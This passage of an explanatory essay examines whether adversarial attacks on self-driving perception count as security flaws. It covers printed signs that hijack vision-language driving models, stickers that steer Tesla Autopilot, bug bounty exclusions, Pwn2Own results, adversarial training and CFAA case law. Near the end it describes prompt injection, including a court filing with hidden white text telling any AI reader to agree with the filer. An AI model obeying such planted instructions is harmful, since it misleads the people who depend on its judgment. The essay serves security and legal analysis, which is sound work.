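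David C therefore has more confidence in conventional software that limits what a system can do, whatever the language model produces. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, responded similarly to CHAI. A representative said in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) that such an attack would matter only if a car relied solely on a vision-language-action model. Mobileye uses several models and a separate component that checks each proposed route. It also collects data from other vehicles, so its system can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored.

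In February 2026, a few weeks before XPeng's planned release, an unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models did not yet have sole control of any production car. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Announces* reports that XPeng's model goes from images to actions without a language step. CHAI attacks the written decision at that step, so the published method may not work on XPeng's cars. But the patches that Wang, Han and colleagues tested did disrupt models that output actions. None of these studies tried either method on an XPeng.

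An independent check on the route, like the ones at Mobileye and Waymo, could stop a car from driving into pedestrians even if a sign directed it to. It would be less useful against a sign that directed the car to take a pointless detour or pull over, because both can be safe and legal. To catch those, the check would also need the passenger's destination and reliable information about whether the road ahead was closed.

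## Can the flaws be reported and repaired? Bug bounties, recalls and retraining

A checking layer like Mobileye's limits the harm from a bad decision but leaves the flaw in the model. Ordinary software has a settled procedure for removing flaws, in which an outsider finds one and reports it to the maker, who writes a patch. Carmakers have built most of their version since 2015. If it can also handle misread signs, that supports the view that attacks on perception are ordinary security failures.

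### From $1,000 for a website to $100,000 for a car

Tesla opened a bug bounty in June 2015, the month before *Wired* published its account of the Jeep hack, but the bounty covered only flaws in Tesla's websites. According to Threatpost, researchers who found a flaw in a car had to report it separately and could not claim the rewards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tesla Debuts Bug Bounty Program* lists payments of $25 to $1,000, with the maximum for command injection, the type of flaw that Miller and Valasek found in the Jeep's navigation software.

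General Motors followed in January 2016 with a disclosure programme, a formal channel for reporting flaws that may or may not offer payment. SecurityWeek's *General Motors Launches Vulnerability Disclosure Program* reports that GM offered no rewards and did not restrict researchers to a list of products. Researchers had to send enough detail for GM to reproduce the flaw and keep it private until GM had fixed it. In return, the company promised not to sue them. Threatpost noted that Tesla was the only other major carmaker with a way for researchers to report flaws.

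People used the channel even without payment. By 2018, more than 500 researchers had found over 700 vulnerabilities for GM, according to Gizmodo's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program*. One was in OnStar, GM's connected-car service. Kevin Tierney, the company's head of product security, said GM could fix it through the telecommunications network without necessarily changing the cars. Sprint's block had protected the Jeeps in a similar way.

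Fiat Chrysler began paying for reports of security flaws in July 2016, a year after it recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Korosec (2016), in *Fiat Chrysler Is Paying the Public to Find Security Flaws*, gives a range of $150 to $1,500 per flaw. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other firms, managed the programme. FCA US (2016) called itself the first full-line carmaker to offer money for vulnerabilities in vehicles. At those rates, a researcher who reported the whole chain of flaws behind the recall would have earned a few thousand dollars.

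Bounties have risen a lot since then. Bugcrowd's *Program updates for Tesla* raised Tesla's maximum for flaws in its products from $10,000 to $15,000, the figure FreightWaves gives in its 2019 article on Keen Security Lab's stickers. A later Bugcrowd notice, *NEW REWARDS section on the brief*, raised the maximum to $100,000. The top band, which starts at $50,000, includes any attack that remotely runs code on a control unit connected to the CAN bus, such as the Autopilot computer. Stellantis, which now owns Fiat Chrysler's brands, has a maximum of $7,500.

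In *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program*, Sam Curry describes how Tesla paid him for a web flaw that he reached through his Model 3. He bought the car in 2019 and began by experimenting with the feature that lets owners nickname their cars.

Most reports earn much less. The electric-vehicle maker Rivian advertises up to $5,000, but its average payout is $629, and it has accepted only 92 of the 589 reports it has received. Kia America accepts reports but pays nothing for them, and so does Boston Dynamics, a leading robot maker, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*.

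### Three years of Pwn2Own Automotive

Hackers can also earn money at Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that the security company Trend Micro holds in Tokyo through its Zero Day Initiative. Contestants attack car computers, dashboard units and electric-vehicle chargers in front of judges, using flaws still unknown to the makers.

The results come from *Announcing Pwn2Own Automotive for 2025* (Childs, 2024), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026). The last column is the total divided by the number of flaws.

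| Contest | New flaws | Prizes paid | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

The 2026 contest had a record 73 entries, according to Briefly's *Automotive systems get pwned at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026), though some failed. Childs reports that 30 entries on the first day produced 37 flaws and $516,500 in prizes. The falling average prize does not show that cars have become easier to attack, because prizes depend on the target and contestants earn less if someone else has already used the same flaw.

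The flaws are familiar. On the last day of the 2026 contest, according to Childs, contestants used buffer overflows against a charger and two dashboard units. Checkoway and colleagues had used a buffer overflow to attack a car 15 years earlier. Other contestants exploited a wrongly set permission and a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. One team took over a fast charger by exploiting the gap between when its software checked something and when it used it, and then installed the video game *Doom*.

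This is weak support for Miller's claim that car security needs no fundamentally new ideas, because the contest could not have produced any other result. Under the rules published by the Zero Day Initiative, a winning entry must "modify the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the target runs the contestant's own instructions. A sticker on a stop sign does not change the execution path, so it could not win. The Tesla targets are also bench units (the car's computers set up on a table), so the contest does not test whether a car misreads the road.

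The largest prize in 2026 was $500,000, for taking complete control of the Autopilot computer remotely. It was worth 50 points and the overall winners finished with 28, so nobody won it in full. Contestants took home about a third of the total on offer, which SecurityWeek put at more than $3 million. A contestant who made Autopilot steer into the wrong lane without breaking into its computer would have won nothing.

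### What the programmes leave out

Tesla's bug bounty explicitly excludes attacks on perception. The exclusions on its Bugcrowd page include "Confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment, such as adding lines to the road". That describes Keen Security Lab's sticker experiment, which Tesla had ruled ineligible in 2019. Such tricks appear there under a joke category whose name combines those of a real catalogue of software weaknesses and the web comic *xkcd*.

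The wording leaves some doubt about whether sensor spoofing, such as firing a laser at a camera, counts as a change to the environment. Tesla's policy, *Product Security*, does not settle the matter. It limits research to the "security mechanisms" of the infotainment system, the gateway, Tesla-developed control units and Tesla's energy products. The Autopilot computer is one of those control units, but few people would call lane detection a security mechanism. The policy does not mention cameras or other sensors.

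General Motors is also silent on this in its policy, which it last revised in October 2025. It invites reports about any of its products and services but rules out speculative ones that lack concrete evidence. It also excludes "Content spoofing / text injection", but the phrase appears in a list of website flaws and almost certainly refers to misleading text on a web page, not to a printed sign that hijacks a language model.

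Two other companies exclude their vehicles from their bug bounties. Google's rewards programme accepts reports about Waymo's websites and apps, but Waymo states that research on its vehicles and driving technology is out of scope. Rivian lists remote control of a vehicle among the outcomes it fears most, but its bounty does not cover vehicles.

| Programme | Maximum reward | Covers the vehicle or robot itself? | Fooled perception |
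|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $100,000 | Yes | Excluded if someone alters the environment |
| General Motors | None stated | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Waymo | None for vehicles | No | Excluded with the rest of the vehicle |
| Rivian | $5,000 | No | Excluded with the rest of the vehicle |
| Boston Dynamics | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Pwn2Own Automotive | $500,000 | Yes, as bench units | Cannot win |

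The exclusion of fooled perception is weak evidence that the industry does not regard it as a security problem, because conventional attacks are excluded too. Tesla also refuses to pay for relay attacks, in which a thief extends the radio signal from an owner's key to unlock the car, and for attacks that disturb a chip's hardware to cause errors. The Pwn2Own rules exclude relay attacks too. GM does not accept reports about dealers' websites that it does not host, although Curry's group got into millions of Kias through a website for dealers. A scope lists the flaws that a company wants outsiders to look for, and companies leave things out for many reasons, including cost and the danger of testing on public roads.

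Fiat Chrysler's bug bounty scope did include one type of sensor, the tyre-pressure sensor, which a copy on the bounty directory FireBounty lists alongside head units and keyless entry. These sensors report to the car by radio, so an attacker can forge the message without changing the pressure in the tyre. In this respect they are much more like the CAN bus than like a camera.

Companies can write bounty terms for trained models when they can say exactly what counts as a failure. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover attacks that extract the exact architecture or settings of a confidential model, but not attacks that extract an approximate version. A reviewer can compare the extracted copy with the original, but it is much harder to decide whether a car should have recognised a badly defaced sign.

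### Reproducing a fault, naming it and fixing it

Companies can most easily pay for a bug when they can reproduce its effect, identify what is at fault and correct it. Reproducibility is the most prominent requirement in the published terms. Tesla and GM both want enough detail to repeat the attack, and Stellantis promises to pay for "reproducible and legitimate vulnerabilities".

Attacks on perception can meet that requirement. Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that made two production cars display a false sign in 97% of runs. At that rate, the three ten-minute attempts that Pwn2Own allows would be plenty. Conventional attacks can be much less reliable. Checkoway and colleagues got past their test car's caller check on about one call in 256, and that was still a vulnerability. A picture may stop working after an update or in different light, but that is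 a reason to reduce the reward rather than refuse it, and Tesla may pay less for an attack that depends on unusual conditions.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Someone reporting the Jeep flaw could name a service that accepted connections from strangers. Someone reporting a misread sign can name the sign and the wrong answer, but often can't identify a component that broke a rule. Tesla replied to Keen that the researchers had changed the road.

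A researcher may still be able to identify a fault elsewhere in the system, such as Autopilot's failure to recognise an oncoming lane or Apollo's use of reflections from the road surface. A programmer could correct either fault, and a security team that had never trained a neural network would understand both reports.

A bounty program also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. At Pwn2Own, if two teams use the same buffer overflow, the judges count it as one flaw and reduce the second team's prize. It is unclear how to apply this rule to stickers, because a search program can produce thousands of patterns that fool the same network. If each pattern counts as a separate vulnerability, the company could owe more in rewards than it can afford. If they all count as one, it owes a reward only to the first person who reports any of them. Tesla does not reward issues it already knows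 about, so its exclusion would make little difference if all the patterns counted as one vulnerability.

Companies write disclosure rules on the assumption that a fix will come. General Motors forbids researchers to publish a vulnerability until it confirms that the repair is finished, even if there is no completion date. Boston Dynamics also requires silence until it can confirm that the flaw is completely fixed. Such rules usually delay publication of a buffer overflow by weeks or months, but they could permanently prevent a researcher from publishing a weakness that engineers can reduce but not remove. Tesla asks only for a reasonable time to correct the problem, which suits that kind of weakness better.

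### Two notes from the same office

The CERT Coordination Center published a note on the Jeep in July 2015 and one on machine learning on 19 March 2020. Such notes normally warn about a flaw in a particular product, but the machine learning note covers every neural network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its error.

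Under the definition used by the CERT Coordination Center, such a network has a vulnerability because someone can take an input x that it labels correctly and find a second input x′, less than some small distance ε from x, that it labels completely differently. This claim fairly describes what attackers achieve with changes that people overlook. It is too strong for any one picture if ε can be arbitrarily small, since a tiny enough change usually leaves the label the same.

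The center calls this a vulnerability in the algorithm and states that an adversary who can interact with such a network can always fool it. Doing so takes from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. In one of the center's three examples, from March 2019, stickers on a closed course made a Tesla change lanes. Another attack, demonstrated in January 2020, used projected images instead of stickers. The center thus publicly listed as a vulnerability an attack for which Tesla would not pay a bounty.

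In its note on the Jeep, the CERT Coordination Center named the maker, listed 13 groups of affected models and gave the software versions that contained the fix. It rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. In its note on machine learning, the center named no maker and notified none, because the flaw belonged to no particular product. That note shows a severity score of 0 only because the fields used to calculate it are blank. The center explained that the impact varies with the system around the network, and that companies rarely reveal which algorithms they use.

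Under "Solution", the authors wrote that they knew of no specific practical solution. They recommended adversarial training, which they called the only well-tested defence, and "standard defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection around the model. They thought machine learning was no different from other software when it came to layered protection.

Both main camps can therefore cite the note in their support. It locates the flaw in the training method, as Comiter had the year before, but treats it as something that belongs in an ordinary vulnerability database. Jonathan Spring, one of its four authors, later co-wrote the CISA post and the workshop report, so the three documents are not independent opinions.

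### Closing a port and retraining a network

Fiat Chrysler's update closed the services that had been listening for outside connections, so a stranger's request would get no response, however cleverly it was written. Anyone with a patched Jeep could check the repair by trying to connect, as Miller and Valasek did. Drivers lost nothing from the change, because none of them needed strangers to be able to reach their head unit.

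Adversarial training works differently. At each step, engineers search for a change that fools the current network, then adjust the network so that it labels the changed picture correctly. In the notation used earlier for attacks on a picture, they choose the network's settings θ to

minimise E [ max J( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The part inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the part outside is ordinary training. In effect, the engineers attack their own network thousands of times and correct it each time an attack succeeds.

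The network learns to resist the kinds of changes the engineers searched for. If they allowed only faint changes across the whole picture, the network may still misread a sign with a few bold stickers. Their search may also miss changes that a more patient attacker will find. The CERT Coordination Center says that adversarial training makes an attack significantly harder but does not guarantee that the model is safe. It also warns against cleaning up pictures before the network receives them and against hiding the directions that an attacker's search would follow. These defences are easier than adversarial training, but both fail if the attacker knows about them.

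Adversarial training can also make the network worse at reading normal signs, as Musser, Spring and colleagues warned about retraining in general. Suppose the outline of a stop sign identifies it correctly in 90% of pictures, while thousands of faint details of colour and texture together identify it in 99%. Ordinary training favours the faint details. An attacker can reverse all of them at once with small changes, as in the model with 10,000 inputs, and the network then gets every altered picture wrong. Adversarial training teaches the network to rely on the outline, which small changes cannot hide. The network then gets 90% of pictures right whether or not anyone attacks it, down from 99% on unaltered pictures.

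Which network is better depends on how common attacks are. If attackers have altered a share a of the signs, the first network's error rate is 0.01 × (1 − a) + a, and the second's is 0.10. The two are equal when

0.01 + 0.99a = 0.10, so a ≈ 0.09

If all errors are equally harmful, the maker should choose the second network only if attackers have altered more than about one sign in 11, which is far more than in any city. The numbers are made up and real trade-offs may be much smaller, but a company could have a sound safety reason to leave a known weakness in place, whereas closing the Jeep's open port involved no such trade-off.

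The results of retraining are also harder to check. Engineers can run every published attack against the new network and report how many still work. The CERT Coordination Center recommends doing so and names free software libraries for it. A low count shows that the network resists most of those attacks, but a new search may find others, and the engineers then have to retrain it again.

Patches can fail in a similar way. Tesla added code signing after Keen Security Lab's first attack in 2016, and Keen got around it the following year. But Keen had to use new flaws, which Tesla could also fix. A well-made program might eventually have no such flaws left, at least on the route from the browser to the brakes, but nobody has shown that a trained detector can reach a point where no picture fools it.

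### Old cars with old flaws

Those who see these attacks as ordinary cybersecurity failures can reasonably reply that this comparison overstates how easily conventional flaws can be fixed. The Jeep patch left the CAN bus open to forged messages, and many control units are too limited to run cryptographic checks, so no software update can add them. A recalled car also stays vulnerable until someone installs the update.

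Tesla's bounty program does not reward certain attacks on infotainment systems built around Tegra, a family of Nvidia chips, including ways around the check on what software runs at startup. Bugcrowd gives no reason, but one likely explanation is that Tesla knows of weaknesses in this hardware that an update cannot fully correct. If so, cars on the road today have permanent flaws unrelated to machine learning.

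Containment is the remaining option for both types of flaw, and the CERT Coordination Center recommended it in both notes. For a perception system, containment can mean adding a second type of sensor, a map, or plausibility checks that reject physically impossible readings, such as the occlusion defence for lidar.

Such a check is useful only if the attack has not also corrupted the information it relies on. In the dirty-road experiment, the Camry's lane-departure warning failed because it used the same lane detection that the attack had fooled. A gateway between the radio and the brakes can fail for a comparable reason, as Tesla's did when it accepted unverified software. Engineers could fix the gateway by adding a signature check. For the Camry, they would have had to give the warning system another source of lane information.

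The reply is strong for cars already on the road, because their owners must accept both an open bus and a fallible camera. It is weaker for new cars, because engineers can build sender authentication into a new network but have no comparable rule to add to a detector.

Bounties could account for this by rewarding reports of containment failures. A researcher would report that a false lane line steered the car towards oncoming traffic and no other system intervened. The company could reproduce the failure on a test track, identify the missing check and add it, without deciding whether the lane detector was at fault. Under its present terms, Tesla would not pay for this report because the researcher had added a line to the road.

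## Do law and regulation treat tricking a machine as hacking it?

Tesla can exclude stickers from its bug bounty by changing the rules, but a prosecutor can charge the person who put them up only if a law covers the act. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found good arguments both for and against applying it. Calo is a legal scholar, and three of his co-authors had helped make the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt's team tested.

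### Stop signs outside a rival's plant

In their main example, an engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that the company's cars speed up instead of stopping. She tells the founder. He takes his own cars off the road, then defaces the stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

The example assumes that the attack works on a real car, which the paper acknowledges nobody had shown. The paper notes that the CFAA would almost certainly apply if the founder had broken into the car and altered its firmware to cause the same crash.

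A driverless car would easily count as a "protected computer", since the term covers almost any computer with a link to interstate commerce, and a court has applied it to a mobile phone. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, single out two clauses that matter for attacks on trained models. One makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

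The founder never entered the car's software. In 2018 that did not fully settle whether the access clause applied, because US appeals courts disagreed about how far it reached. Some thought that a person with a valid login broke the law by using it for an improper purpose.

The US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) ended that disagreement. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was paid in an FBI sting to search a number-plate database. His department banned personal searches, but his valid login gave him access to the records. The Court reversed his conviction. It held that access means entering a computer system or a part of one, and that the test is whether the gates are "up or down" for that person, regardless of motive.

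A federal appeals court used the same meaning in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that customers had asked Perplexity's software agent to shop for them on Amazon. The judges thought the customers, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the agent worked through the customer's own machine and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They were ruling only on a temporary order, and said a more autonomous agent might change the result.

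Neither decision concerned a car, but both make the access clause hard to apply to the founder. He didn't go through a gate, and the car's camera collected the picture. The clause also requires obtaining information, and he obtained none from the car.

According to *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, it is still unclear after *Van Buren* whether a company can make access unauthorized through a warning letter or its terms of service. That could matter to someone who sends test pictures to a company's online model, whereas someone who tricks a car with tape has not agreed to any terms.

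The second clause, which covers transmission, doesn't require access, so it gives the prosecutor a better chance. Calo and colleagues suggest that the founder caused the transmission of "information" from the sign to the car. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper led by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, similarly argues that stickers transmit code that damages the car.

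Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly before. In *United States v. Mitra*, which Calo and colleagues describe, a man jammed the radio system that a local police department and its emergency call centre relied on, and the court held that his radio signal was a transmission. Calo and colleagues still think it "feels like a stretch" to call small changes to what a camera sees a transmission.

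That seems right for stickers, since a sticker sends nothing and only changes the light that the sign reflects. But someone who jams a car's radar or fires a laser at its lidar is sending a signal to disrupt a machine, much as Mitra did. The 1986 law may therefore apply more easily to attacks on sensors that contain no trained model than to adversarial examples.

The founder has a decent defence on authorisation. The car's makers built it to read whatever signs it passes, and he didn't bypass a security check. Calo and colleagues compare his case to *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing a video-poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register him as the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable, because he had not circumvented anything.

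The comparison is imperfect because Kane pressed buttons that any player could press, while the founder had no right to alter a stop sign. But the CFAA is about permission to do things to a computer, not permission to alter a sign. *Kane* is also an unpublished decision, which gives it little weight as precedent.

The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said that this definition and the related one of "loss" focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. Siva Kumar and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that altered inputs cause no damage in this sense. The model gives a wrong answer, but nobody has deleted or corrupted anything, and the model works as well afterwards as before.

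They were thinking, though, of a paying customer who sends misleading pictures to an online image-recognition service. Their list of what counts as damage includes physical destruction, and a crash may destroy a car's computers. Damage is therefore easier to prove against the founder than against their customer, but the prosecutor would also have to show that he intended it. Someone who used false signs to strand a fleet of taxis might be liable too. Calo and colleagues cite a case in which a flood of calls and emails counted as damage because the business could no longer make full use of its systems.

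So a claim under the access clause would probably fail. A claim under the transmission clause is arguable, though its weakest point is whether the attack counts as a "transmission". Calo and colleagues expected judges to read the statute broadly when public safety was at stake, as the court did in *Mitra*. *Van Buren* points towards a narrower reading, but it concerned only the access clause, and a judge in a case involving an injured pedestrian could reasonably decide that it doesn't affect the transmission clause.

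### Poisoned data and printed sentences

Other attacks on trained models fit the CFAA better. While *Van Buren* was pending, Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading. The table gives their conclusions under that reading for the attacks most relevant to cars and robots.

| Attack | Violates the access clause? | Violates the damage clause? |
|---|---|---|
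| Altering an input to fool the model | No | No |
| Copying the model by asking it many questions | No | No |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Yes |
| Corrupting a model while someone downloads it | Yes | Possibly |
| Exploiting an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | Yes | Yes |

These are predictions by researchers and lawyers, not rulings. If they are right, the law divides the attacks that Comiter grouped together. Poisoning would count as hacking because it corrupts the model. A sticker leaves the model as its maker trained it, which is why the attack seemed new to Comiter and partly why it would fall outside the statute.

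Printed instructions are harder to classify. In the undergraduate article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna applies *Van Buren* to text that someone plants where an AI agent will read it. The person who plants the text never goes through a gate, and the agent that does has permission. Khanna suggests that courts could start from the way they treat SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers unauthorised because it gets information out of a server by an improper route.

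The damage clause is more promising for a prosecutor. A sign with written instructions for a robot to drive on is a "command" in the everyday sense, unlike a few black and white rectangles. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language is enough, and adds that the harm depends on a decision by the agent. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, thinks some prompt injection may break federal law, although his subject is people who get chatbots to ignore their content restrictions.

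Companies have begun to argue in court that tricking a machine counts as hacking it. OpenEvidence (2025), which runs a medical AI service, accused Pathway Medical of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act through prompt injection. It dropped the suit in October 2025, after a defendant in another of its cases had bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in that other case.

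*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a simpler approach, taken by a judge in Connecticut in August 2026. A man representing himself had filed motions with hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading them to agree with him. The judge noticed the odd gaps on a paper copy and sanctioned the man under the rule that people must file documents in good faith. That rule applies however the trick works.

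### If tricking counts as hacking

Calo and colleagues worry about the consequences of convicting the founder under the CFAA. In another of their examples, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition system mistake her for someone else. Like the founder, she has altered what a camera sees to mislead a computer. A court that had treated the stop sign as a transmission would struggle to explain why her made-up face was not one too.

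The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't always require physical harm, so harm can't separate the tricks that count as hacking from those that don't. A traveller who wears make-up at an airport to avoid facial recognition might be committing a federal crime if the system runs on a government computer that officials use for security. The law also covers attempts, so someone who defaces a stop sign may have tried to attack every passing car, including those driven by people.

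The Supreme Court found a similar objection persuasive in *Van Buren*, noting that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who check the news at work or use a false name online. Judges who took that seriously would probably hesitate to create an offence that covered wearing make-up.

Researchers would also be at risk, since the CFAA has no exemption for them, unlike the law that protects digital copyright locks, which exempts encryption research. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that people who study generative AI have begun to receive the kind of legal threats that security researchers know well.

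In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research, according to its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. To qualify, the researcher must do the work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, plan it to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that type of device or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort a device's owner doesn't qualify.

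The policy has two gaps for people who test perception. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* says that it has no effect on civil suits, so a carmaker could still sue. The department also defines the research it protects as "accessing a computer". Wang, Xie and colleagues drove rented cars past printed signs at 5 mph and were careful about safety, but they did not obviously access a computer. If a court ever decided that a sign transmits information to a car, the law could apply to a team like theirs even though the wording of the exemption might not protect them.

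### If it does not

The founder would almost certainly still be punished, because tampering with a road sign and hurting someone are unlawful even when the victim's car has no driver. This is a good reason not to stretch the CFAA, and the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on advised against amending hacking law to cover attacks on AI. The case for a new offence is stronger where a trick does harm that older laws don't cover, such as stopping a city's taxis without touching them or anyone's property.

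The larger problem is that if fooling a model isn't hacking, makers might conclude that they have no duty to prevent it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brings cases against companies whose security falls well below good practice, treating this as unfair or deceptive to customers. But Calo and colleagues note that these cases all involved companies that had failed to protect personal data from conventional hacking. The CFAA doesn't help, because it creates no liability for designing or selling a vulnerable product.

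They admit that it looks inconsistent to want a narrow definition of hacking for defendants and a broad one for manufacturers. But they argue that the FTC doesn't need to call these attacks hacking. It could treat weak resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfairness. Khanna proposes something related for AI agents and cites a precedent from 2003, when the clothing company Guess settled with the FTC over its failure to protect customers against SQL injection.

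SQL injection had a known fix, however, so it was fair to blame a company that hadn't applied it. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* explains why a court would find it harder to assign blame when someone tricks a drone. No industry standard separates careful from negligent development of a trained model, and even a very good image-recognition system makes some errors that an attacker can find. The drone's maker may also have adapted a model that academics published and run it on another company's servers, so it is hard to tell whose part failed.

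A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by judging the vehicle instead of the model, much as a bounty for containment failures would.

### Rules for the vehicle

Vehicle-safety law already works more like this, because it is concerned with danger on the road. In the United States, makers must recall vehicles with safety-related defects, which under the statute can include defects in performance. Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall went through the same system as recalls for faulty brakes, although the Jeep was dangerous only if someone attacked it.

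That definition doesn't require the attacker to break into the car's systems. A car that drove through junctions whenever someone put tape on a stop sign could also qualify, if the risk was unreasonable. The maker would presumably answer, as Tesla did to Keen Security Lab, that the attack was unrealistic and the driver would take over. A robotaxi company could argue only that the attack was unrealistic, because its cars have no driver to take over.

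UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States, explicitly covers cybersecurity. A manufacturer must show the authorities that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and has assessed them for each vehicle type it sells. Most of the threats the regulation lists are break-ins, but the list also includes false satellite-positioning messages and tampering with what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. As adopted in 2020, the regulation didn't mention inputs designed to fool a trained model, though manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list.

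Under ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers rate each threat by the harm it could cause and how feasible it is. This analysis can cover a sticker attack if someone thinks to include it. ISO/PAS 8800, a safety document from 2024, covers errors by AI components that could make a vehicle behave dangerously, and many such errors need no attacker.

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions such attacks. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. As adopted in 2024, however, the Act does not apply that article directly to cars, which have their own approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law for AI used as a safety component.
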